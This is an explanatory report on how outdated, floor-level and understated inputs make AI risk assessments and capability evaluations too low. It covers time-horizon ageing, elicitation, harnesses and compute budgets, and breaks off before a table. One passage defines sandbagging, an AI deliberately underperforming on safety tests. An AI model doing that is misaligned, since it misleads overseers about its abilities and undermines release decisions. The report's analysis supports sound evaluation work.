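# Outdated and Understated Inputs in AI Risk Assessments and Capability Evaluations

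## What AI risk assessments take in, and three ways their inputs can be too low

An AI risk assessment is an estimate of the harm an AI system could cause and how likely that harm is. Developers and regulators use them to decide whether a company should release a system and what precautions it should take. The EU AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call on developers to carry out these assessments. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that these texts leave the method largely open.

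Jackson and colleagues sort the inputs to AI risk assessments into experimental data, such as test results; historical data, such as incident reports; and expert judgement. All of these end up as numbers, and any of the numbers can be too low because it is old, because it is only a minimum, or because someone recorded too little. Unless another error offsets it, a number that is too low makes the system look safer than it is.

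### From a test to a decision

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Testers might give a language model forty hacking exercises and report the percentage it solves. During the test, software called a harness supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. Testers also try to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training, which is called elicitation. Instead of a percentage, some evaluators report a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%, measured by how long a skilled human would need.

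Developers mostly compare the result with a limit in a safety framework, a company's published rules on which test results call for which precautions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company sets "indicative thresholds" for automated tests in advance, scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper study. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the group's recommendations. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

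OpenAI went through this chain in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. Before reaching a final finding, OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, making it the company's first model at that level. The general release came two days later. OpenAI had already delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers at first. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting the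 framework in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed thresholds in the document, much of which was first set out in 2023.

This kind of comparison leads to a decision without estimating harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that company frameworks set limits on capabilities, which are only the source of a risk, and leave out who would attack, whom they would target, and how. They propose putting the test score into a risk model instead.

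### The four-factor formula

A risk model is a calculation that turns estimates of actors, attempts, success and harm into an estimate of expected damage. Each quantity in it is a risk factor. For deliberate misuse Murray and colleagues use four:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 criminal groups each attempt a certain fraud 10 times a year, that 5% of attempts succeed and that each success costs the victim $50,000. The baseline, meaning the risk without AI, is then 2,000 attempts, 100 successes and an expected harm of $5 million a year.

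Nobody can directly observe how often these groups would succeed with the help of a model that is not yet on the market. Murray and colleagues therefore infer the factor from a risk indicator, something measurable such as a test score. They show experts one exercise from a test and ask them to imagine a model for which it is the hardest exercise within reach, meaning that the model solves it more than nine times in ten and mostly fails at anything harder. How likely would attackers with full access to that model be to succeed? The experts answer for about five exercises of rising difficulty, and their answers trace a curve from test score to factor value. (Gathering estimates in this way is expert elicitation, which has nothing to do with eliciting a model's abilities.)

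If the curve puts the chance of success at 8% for the new model, expected harm rises from $5 million to $8 million. The $3 million difference is the uplift, meaning the increase in a risk, or in what a person can do, from access to an AI system. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper that applies the method to nine cyber risk models, counts uplift in the chance of success, in the number of attacks, and in the size and defences of the targets attackers can reach.

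Suppose the developer has a rule against releasing a model if the expected harm is above $10 million. At an 8% chance of success, the expected harm is $8 million, so the developer releases the model. The break-even value is a 10% chance, the point at which the decision would change. If the test missed part of the model's ability and the true chance is 12%, the true expected harm is $12 million, and the developer has released a model that should not have been released under its own rule. A sensitivity check repeats the calculation with 10% or 12% instead of 8% to see how much the conclusion depends on that figure.

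### Outdated, floor-level and understated inputs

An outdated input is a value that was right when measured but no longer describes the present. An accurate survey in January finds 200 groups committing the fraud. By October there are 350, but the risk model still uses 200.

A floor-level input shows only that the true figure is at least as high as the recorded value. For example, a model might complete every task in a test whose longest task takes a skilled person six hours, and the testers would record a time horizon of six hours. The true horizon could be ten hours or sixty. Statisticians call such a value censored, because it is known only to lie beyond the instrument's limit. A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. A poor harness or a small computing budget can also leave testers with only a minimum, because failure under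 those conditions is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

An understated input is a value that was already too low when recorded, because of missing reports, omissions or deliberate underperformance. If a hundred companies suffer a fraud and thirty report it, the official register shows thirty. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues note that the common portals for tracking software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's contribution, even where other sources confirm it. An AI system can also deliberately do worse in a safety test than it would in real use, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the abilities it studies because it would undermine the validity of the test.

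Floor-level and understated inputs overlap somewhat, since a register with thirty entries also proves that there were at least thirty cases. In practice, they differ in where the shortfall arises. A limit on task length or computing budget is part of the test, and anyone who knows the test can see it. But if seventy frauds go unreported, nothing in the register shows that they are missing.

A figure can be both old and a minimum. Suppose an analyst uses the six-hour time horizon ten months later for the systems then on the market. Both definitions apply, and each problem needs a different fix. Running the same test on the newest model makes the figure current, but the result is six hours again because the test cannot measure anything longer. A longer test on the old model removes that limit but describes a system that is no longer the most capable. The analyst needs a longer test on a current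 system. Until then, "at least six hours" remains true as long as abilities do not decline, so the figure is easy to defend even as it becomes less useful.

An old figure can also overstate a risk. If the 8% chance of success was estimated before the likely victims installed better fraud filters, and the chance is now 3%, the input is too high. It still counts as outdated, because the definition doesn't require the error to be in a particular direction. Jackson and colleagues describe most current risk models as snapshots of a likely attack against an assumed state of defence, whereas attackers and defenders both change their practices from month to month.

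Outdated inputs can make an analyst overestimate some risk factors and underestimate others. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to talk a model into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol refused 59%. An analyst who used the old refusal rate for Astra would assume that 41% of such requests get through instead of 8.5%, almost five times too many. If the analyst also used the old model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, that factor would be too low. An old figure therefore needs checking, but an analyst has to look at the particular risk factor to learn which way it has moved.

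### Noise, wrong structure and inflated scores

Test results also vary by chance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that results can be highly sensitive to small differences in prompting and implementation. Four runs of one test might give 36%, 43%, 39% and 42%, and more runs would make the average more precise. But if the harness lacks a tool that the model needs, the scores from all the runs will be too low, and their close agreement is not evidence that the average is right.

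A risk model can also go wrong when every number in it is correct. Multiplying the average number of actors by the average chance of success assumes that the two do not rise and fall together. Murray and colleagues concede that they do not measure this link, although one could expect more people to try an attack that is more likely to work. For example, there might be two equally likely futures. In one, AI helps little, and 100 groups succeed 4% of the time; in the other, it helps a lot, and 300 groups succeed 12% of the time. The averages are 200 groups and 8%, which gives a risk estimate of $8 million if the other factors are unchanged. Calculating each future separately gives $2 million and $18 million, an average of $10 million. Measuring the inputs better would not close that gap, because the formula ignores the link between them. Nor would it account for attack types that nobody has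 modelled. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper warned that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on total risk, since they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios.

Other faults raise a score. If the answers to a test have leaked into a model's training data, the model can score well by recall. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known security flaws. OpenAI was concerned about leaked answers, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra again far outperformed GPT‑5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to explain all of the first result. Still, the original 100% could have overstated or understated Astra's ability, since leaked answers could have raised it and a perfect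 score does not show how the model would do on harder tasks.

### Why the direction of an error matters

Suppose each of the four factors in the formula is equally likely to be 25% too high or 20% too low, independently of the others. In six of the sixteen possible combinations, the errors cancel exactly. In eight, the final estimate is off by a factor of about 1.6, and in two, by a factor of about 2.4. If all four factors are instead always 20% too low, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, of the true value. A true expected harm of $12 million would then be estimated at $4.9 million, well below the developer's $10 million limit.

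The gap between random and one-directional errors widens as inputs are added. With ten factors, random errors of this size typically make the product wrong by a factor of about two, while ten errors in the low direction shrink it to roughly a ninth of its true value. On a logarithmic scale, the typical random error in the product grows with the square root of the number of inputs, while the one-directional error grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Averaging *n* independent expert estimates shrinks the random part of the error in proportion to 1/√*n*, but does not reduce a shortfall common to all the experts.

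For errors to cancel out, they also need to be independent, and there is good reason to doubt that they are in AI risk models. Two public test sets, Cybench and BountyBench, are the main risk indicators in the cyber risk models, so a weakness in one of them can affect several factors. Murray and colleagues use the same group of experts for all the estimates in a model, which saves effort but means that a misjudgement the experts share can also affect several factors. Their simulation then draws thousands of values from the ranges the experts gave. If those ranges are all too low, the range around the final estimate will be too low as well, however wide it is.

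Real assessments contain errors in both directions. Jackson and colleagues expect that leaving out the interplay of attackers, targets and defences can lead to overestimates as well as underestimates. An outdated view of defences may offset an undermeasured model, but we have no reason to expect the two errors to be equal in size. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore requires a safety margin, a deliberate gap between a measured value and the limit at which action is required. Its reasons include improvements in capability after the assessment and tests that fail to bring out what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave the margin out.

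## Outdated inputs

By the time an analyst puts a capability figure into a risk model, the AI system it describes has usually been on the market for a while. The delay builds up between release and testing, between testing and publication, and between publication and use.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes a widely quoted series of time horizons. The dated log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* illustrates the first two delays. METR added OpenAI's GPT-5 on 6 August 2025, around its release. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and METR added it eleven weeks later, on 3 February 2026. One evaluation takes at least a week or two. METR runs the model six times on each task, restarts runs that break, and has people check suspicious runs for cheating. It also skips some models. In August 2026 it had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3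 or GPT-5.5, so anyone who needed one had to use an older model's.

Testers can avoid the first delay if they get access to a model before its release. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and published its summary on 22 September, the day of the launch. But counting from the release date can also understate the delay, because a developer may use a model internally before releasing it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was using several unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October. For a risk that arises inside the company, such as AI speeding up AI research, a figure for the best public model is out of date from the start.

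The delay between publication and use has no natural end, because a figure stays in a risk model until somebody replaces it.

This matters only if the figure is used to represent the best systems available. GPT-5's time horizon does not go out of date in this way when the assessment covers only GPT-5.

### The ageing factor

If the time horizon of the best models doubles at a steady pace, the size of the error follows from the age of the figure:

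ageing factor = 2^(age / doubling time)

Suppose an analyst uses a two-hour time horizon that is 12 months old. If the horizon doubles every 7 months, it has since grown by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, and the best current models would have a horizon of about six and a half hours. If it doubles every 4 months, it has doubled three times, and the current horizon would be 16 hours.

A result's age should be counted from the model's release rather than from the test, because METR plots time horizons against release dates and estimates the doubling time from that plot. Each part of the delay multiplies the error. If METR tests a model one month after release, publishes two months later, and an analyst uses the result nine months after that, a 4-month doubling time makes the figure too low by a factor of 1.2 × 1.4 × 4.8, which is again 8. Even if METR tested and published instantly, the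 analyst's figure would still be too low by a factor of 4.8.

The factor depends heavily on the doubling time, and more so as the figure gets older:

| Age of the figure | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 88.6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8.0 | 17 |
| 18 months | 5.9 | 23 | 73 |

For a three-month-old figure, the choice between these doubling times makes little difference. For an 18-month-old figure, the correction factor could be anywhere from 6 to 73, so the analyst is better off looking for a newer measurement.

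### Which doubling time to use

In March 2025, METR estimated that models' time horizons had doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, 228 instead of 170. The new doubling time was 196.5 days since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. These doubling times give a 12-month-old figure ageing factors of 3.6, 6.9 and 17.

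Part of the apparent speed-up came from the new tasks. For mostly the same models, METR found a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days on the old set and 131 days on the new one. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of the much older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, but it considers the new set an improvement overall. In March it corrected a mistake in its statistical method that had affected the measurements, so the January figures call for some caution.

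By November 2026, four months had become the usual figure for the doubling time of METR's time horizon. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, gives it as the pace in METR's original plot. The coverage was prompted by a new METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Four months is a reasonable default for software tasks like METR's, and seven months is now more suitable as a low case.

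The pace of growth seems to be better established than the horizons. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although some tasks have few successful human attempts or none. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) included that uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons changed far more, by 28–47% when the analysis took failed human attempts into account, and by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount cancels out of the ageing factor, which is a ratio, but it remains in the updated horizon, so an analyst who multiplies a two-hour horizon by 8 carries over any error in the two hours.

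Growth rates also go out of date. The Indian Express reports METR's finding that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of many tests have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of this figure, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the wider assessment. The index also isn't a time horizon, so an analyst can't simply apply the 1.9 to the doubling time. But when the pace changes, the analyst has to add up the doublings period by period. Six months at a 7-month doubling time and six at a 4-month one make 0.86 + 1.5 = 2.36 doublings, a factor of 5.1, whereas using the 7-month doubling time for the whole year would give a factor of 3.3.

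### Why the ageing factor is not a factor of risk

A time horizon that is eight times too low does not make the estimated harm eight times too low. METR derives the horizon from a curve that links the length of a task to a model's chance of completing it. A simple curve of this shape is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^k)

where k sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the horizon rises from one hour to eight, and take k = 1 for illustration. On a five-minute task the chance of success goes from 92% to 99%. On a one-hour task it goes from 50% to 89%, and on a 16-hour task from 6% to 33%. If an attack depended on that task alone and nothing else changed, the same ageing factor would raise expected harm by 7%, by 78% or to almost six times its former level. With a steeper curve, k = 2, the chance on the 16-hour task goes from 0.4% to 20%, a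 fiftyfold rise. So the risk can grow by much less than the ageing factor or by much more, depending on how hard the attack is for the model. Attackers' numbers and victims' defences also change in the meantime, and the formula contains neither.

Equal multiples of task length also don't mean equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. Fithian found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take humans longer are hardly any harder for AI systems, while outside that range difficulty rises with human time. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

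There is also a dispute over whether the trend holds outside METR's tests. METR concedes that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, because they are self-contained and a program can score them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real research tasks its AI could complete at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. His evidence comes mainly from OpenAI and covers a few months, and he says Anthropic has not released comparable data. METR's November study gives him some support. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. An analyst who applied the 4-month doubling time to a task that takes judgement could therefore overcorrect and produce too high an estimate.

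### A forecast overtaken before publication

Expert estimates go out of date too, and it can be harder to tell when they have, because the assumptions behind them are often unstated. A rare exception is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), in which respondents stated theirs. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's answer was 0.3%.

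The respondents then considered thirteen scenarios in which language models had gained a particular ability. In one, AI matched the top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in virology experiments, and the median expert put the risk at 1.5%. Several other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

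According to the full report, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. To check this forecast, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had five teams of virologists take the test. They found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best team in April 2025, a few months after the survey and before its publication.

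The 0.3% was therefore out of date when it appeared. Each respondent's overall forecast should be an average over the futures they thought possible. If someone gave the virology scenario a 10% chance of coming true in time and put the risk at 1.5% if it did, an overall forecast of 0.3% implies a risk of about 0.17% if it did not:

0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% ≈ 0.3%

Once AI matches top virologists, the 0.17% estimate no longer applies, and by their own reasoning this person should now say 1.5%. At the very least, it would be wrong to quote 0.3% as these experts' estimate for that scenario.

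The true risk is not necessarily 1.5%. That figure is also a judgement, and there is no record of past AI-assisted epidemics to check it against. The experts were badly wrong about when AI would reach the threshold. They may still be right about what would happen afterwards, but after that error there is little reason to trust them on it. They may also have assumed that an AI able to match virologists would be more useful in other ways than o3 turned out to be. Finally, both figures are group medians, which may not satisfy the equation above even if each member's forecasts do.

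Safeguards could also have changed the figure. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass their safety rules and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Updating the figure for the new ability but not for new safeguards would overstate the risk.

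### The wet-lab trial of 2025

Inferring a higher risk from a good test score assumes that AI helps people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

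The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. With so few successes, the result is compatible with a wide range of effects. The authors calculate that a trial with such low success rates would have only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

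Other results leaned towards some benefit from AI. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The authors then pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

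Much the same generation of models helped novices far more with biology problems on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, though the study had only 57 participants. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices in the laboratory could not recognise wrong answers or ask the right follow-up questions. In the DNA task, the models often produced incorrect sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

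Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast of 12% success in the internet group and 27% in the AI group. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. Forecasters in the earlier study expected high test scores later than they came, but the forecasters in this one overestimated how much AI would help in practice. Raising their forecasts on the assumption that experts always underestimate AI risk would have made them less accurate.

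The same survey provides a rough check on the 1.5% figure. The institute began this work in August 2025, months after o3 had matched the virologists. If respondents had accepted the earlier group's reasoning, their estimates of epidemic risk in 2028 should have been near 1.5%, but the median was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the respondents were different people, the question also counted outbreaks with $1 trillion in damage, and it is unclear how many respondents had o3's result in mind. Still, this is a reason not to treat 1.5% as the updated expert view. The median among the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results of the trial.

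The trial is good evidence that high scores on biology tests did not turn into large gains for beginners in a laboratory in mid-2025. That finding still weakens any argument that infers risk directly from a test score, even for a newer model. But the upper limit of 2.62 applies to the models, the users and the eight weeks of the trial. GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the end. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues expect users' skill to change and point to newer, specialised biology models that make fewer errors of the kind that held participants back. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

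The ageing formula can't fill the gap, because it gives an impossible success rate. By late November 2026, 17 months had passed since the trial started. At a 4-month doubling time, that gives a factor of 19. The trial's pooled analysis puts the effect of AI on completing the three core tasks at a factor of 1.32. Multiplying 1.32 by 19 and by the internet group's 6.6% gives a success rate of 166%. Laboratory success has no known doubling time, and finding one would take repeated trials. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected little change, with 7% succeeding with AI if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The same forecasters had just overestimated this quantity by a factor of five, and some of them may have overreacted to the correction. If a repeat found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of epidemic risk would rise to 0.7%.

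### A model of how evidence decays

If evidence loses its value with time, an organisation could calculate when to renew it. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, proposed a way to do this in June 2026. They start from a number between 0 and 1 for how confident a decision-maker can be that a decision, such as releasing a model, is justified by the evidence. The organisation sets a threshold in advance, higher for more dangerous decisions, and acts only if confidence exceeds it. Without new evidence, confidence falls:

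confidence after time t = initial confidence × e^(−λt)

The decay rate λ depends on the system's environment. A simple classifier in a stable setting might keep its certificate for years, while an AI agent in a fast-changing market might need a new one within weeks. Re-certification is due when confidence drops to the threshold, after a time of ln(initial confidence / threshold) / λ. For example, if initial confidence is 0.95, the threshold is 0.80 and confidence halves every 12 months, re-certification is due after about three months.

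The advantage over a fixed annual review is that fast-moving risks get checked more often. However, Srivastava and Sah state that as evidence ages, confidence falls to what it would be with no evidence, but the exponential in their formula falls to zero. These are the same only if a decision-maker without evidence would have no confidence in the decision. If that person's confidence would instead be 0.5, for example, and only the part above 0.5 decays, the same numbers give seven months instead of three.

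The smooth curve is also unrealistic, as Srivastava and Sah acknowledge in a footnote. They call the exponential illustrative and note that decay is often discontinuous. The virology forecast is a good example. Its assumption about AI's abilities held until a particular model failed to fit it, so a schedule tied to a slow decay would have missed the change. (Events that should prompt an update are a separate topic.)

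Estimating λ is harder. Srivastava and Sah want organisations to estimate it from data but give no measured values, and an organisation that tests a system only once doesn't have the data to do so. For time horizons, the doubling time gives a more direct way to estimate how long a result stays valid. If the best model has a horizon of two hours and a safety rule applies at eight hours, the horizon must double twice to reach the threshold. The result is then valid for eight months from the model's release if the doubling time is 4 months, and for fourteen months if it is 7. A cautious developer would renew it well before then. This method works only for quantities with a measured trend, and laboratory skill has none so far.

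Applying one decay rate to a whole body of evidence ignores that some claims go out of date faster than others. Proof that some model can carry out an attack stays valid as long as the model remains available and the targets remain vulnerable, but evidence that no model can do it may be outdated by the next release. A decision to release a system usually depends on the second kind of claim, so its evidence tends to age faster. An analyst also can't tell from lower confidence alone whether to raise or lower the estimate.

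### Reference points that age

Uplift is a comparison between what people can do with a model and what they can do at a baseline, and either part can go out of date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses a baseline of "tools available in 2021" to assess how much a model helps would-be makers of biological weapons. The cyber risk models described earlier also use a fixed reference point, the level of AI capability in October 2025.

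There is a good argument for using a fixed baseline from before capable chatbots became common, because a baseline updated as new models come out would miss most of the growth in risk across releases. Suppose a developer releases five models in a row, and each makes attackers 20% more likely to succeed than the one before. Each increase looks small, but the fifth model raises the chance of success by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, over the fixed baseline.

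But the old baseline gradually stops describing what people could do without the model. In the invented fraud example, expected harm is $5 million a year without AI and $8 million with the new model. If the $5 million dates from 2021, and fraudsters have since found better non-AI tools that would raise it to $7 million today, the model adds $1 million of harm, not $3 million. The total is still $8 million, so a developer whose rule concerns total harm can keep using the old baseline, but one whose rule concerns uplift would attribute harm to the model that it did not cause.

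A pre-AI baseline is also hard to reproduce in an experiment. Hong and colleagues had to block chatbots and AI search summaries on both the devices and the network to give their control group an internet without AI. Four of the 76 participants still reported occasional use of AI tools, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. Blocking also cannot remove AI-written text from ordinary web pages or erase what participants have already learned from chatbots. If such help raises the control group's success, the measured uplift will be lower than it would be against a true 2021 baseline.

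Researchers also can't safely replace the control group with an estimate. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, almost three times the actual share. If they had tested only the AI group and compared its 5.2% completion rate with that assumption, they would have concluded that AI made novices much worse at the tasks.

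## Test scores that show only a minimum

Testing the newest model gives an up-to-date score, but that score can still be far below what the model can do. This is easy to miss when a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, because the failure looks like good news.

### From a failed test to a safe model

Arguments for a model's safety often rest on failed tests, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out. Written out in full, the argument is:

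1. The model failed the test.
2. A model with the ability would have passed.
3. Therefore, the model lacks the ability.
4. A model without the ability can't help anyone cause the harm.
5. Therefore, the model is safe as far as this harm is concerned.

Weak elicitation makes the second premise false. If the harness doesn't let the model run code, for example, the model will fail a hacking exercise whether or not it has the skill. The fourth premise is about attackers, and it can be false even if the testing was perfect. An attacker might supply the missing skill, or find a route to the harm that the testers did not think of.

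A model can also fail a test before it reaches the part that matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated network focused on the technology that controls industrial equipment. The model did not complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI cautioned that the result does not necessarily show the model is bad at attacking industrial systems.

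A success is much easier to interpret, since a model that completes a task without cheating can evidently do it. What a failure proves depends on how likely the test was to bring out the ability if the model had it. Suppose there is an even chance, before the test, that a model can carry out a certain attack. With good elicitation, a model that has the ability passes 90% of the time, and one that lacks it always fails. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is

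(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 9%

If poor elicitation means that a capable model passes a test only 30% of the time, and an incapable model always fails, then failing the test lowers the estimated chance that a model is capable from 50% to just 41%.

### Prompts, tools and the harness

The techniques in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include better prompts and tools, picking the best of several answers, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

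Barnett and Thiergart give an older example from cybersecurity. In its first test on a set of buffer overflows, a type of memory flaw, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5%. Another team then built a better harness, and the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. An analyst who had entered 5% in a risk model would have understated GPT-4 Turbo's first-attempt success rate by a factor of 14.

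A result from September 2026 shows that the harness can still have a large effect on scores, even with more capable models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, whose rules and goal the player must work out by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same day. ARC Prize, which runs the test, got the lower score with its Standard harness, where Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

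The headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts, but this does not explain the gap. At the "max" setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At "high", it scored 54.8% and 99.9%, and at "low", 17.5% and 98.0%. The runs with the adapter were also cheaper, with the cost at "max" falling from about $26,000 to $17,000.

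The right score to use depends on the analyst's question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's own tools. Mixing the two can make progress look faster than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how Astra's 99.9% with the adapter spread alongside the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%. TNW had itself published the mismatched comparison.

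### Computing budget

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task. Until late 2025, this cap rarely mattered much in cyber tests, because models got stuck early and a higher cap only raised the cost of failed attempts.

AISI and the security company Irregular gave models 10 to 50 times the usual token budget for *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so a criminal group could easily afford budgets that many testers had not tried.

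The effect on time horizons is larger. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon on cyber tasks, at 80% reliability, from about 2 hours to 14. The number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a human needs. AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that determine the horizon. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

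Newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones, so a low token cap hides more of their ability and also makes progress look slower. For models from the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times as 40–50 days at the higher limit and 67–91 days at the lower one. The ageing factor depends on the doubling time, so a six-month-old cyber horizon would be too low by a factor of about 5 if the doubling time is 79 days, and about 17 if it is 45 days.

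More compute does not help on every test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual on five tests outside cybersecurity. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly, up to a very high limit. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the usual budget and, separately, how much better the models did with repeated submissions than with their first.

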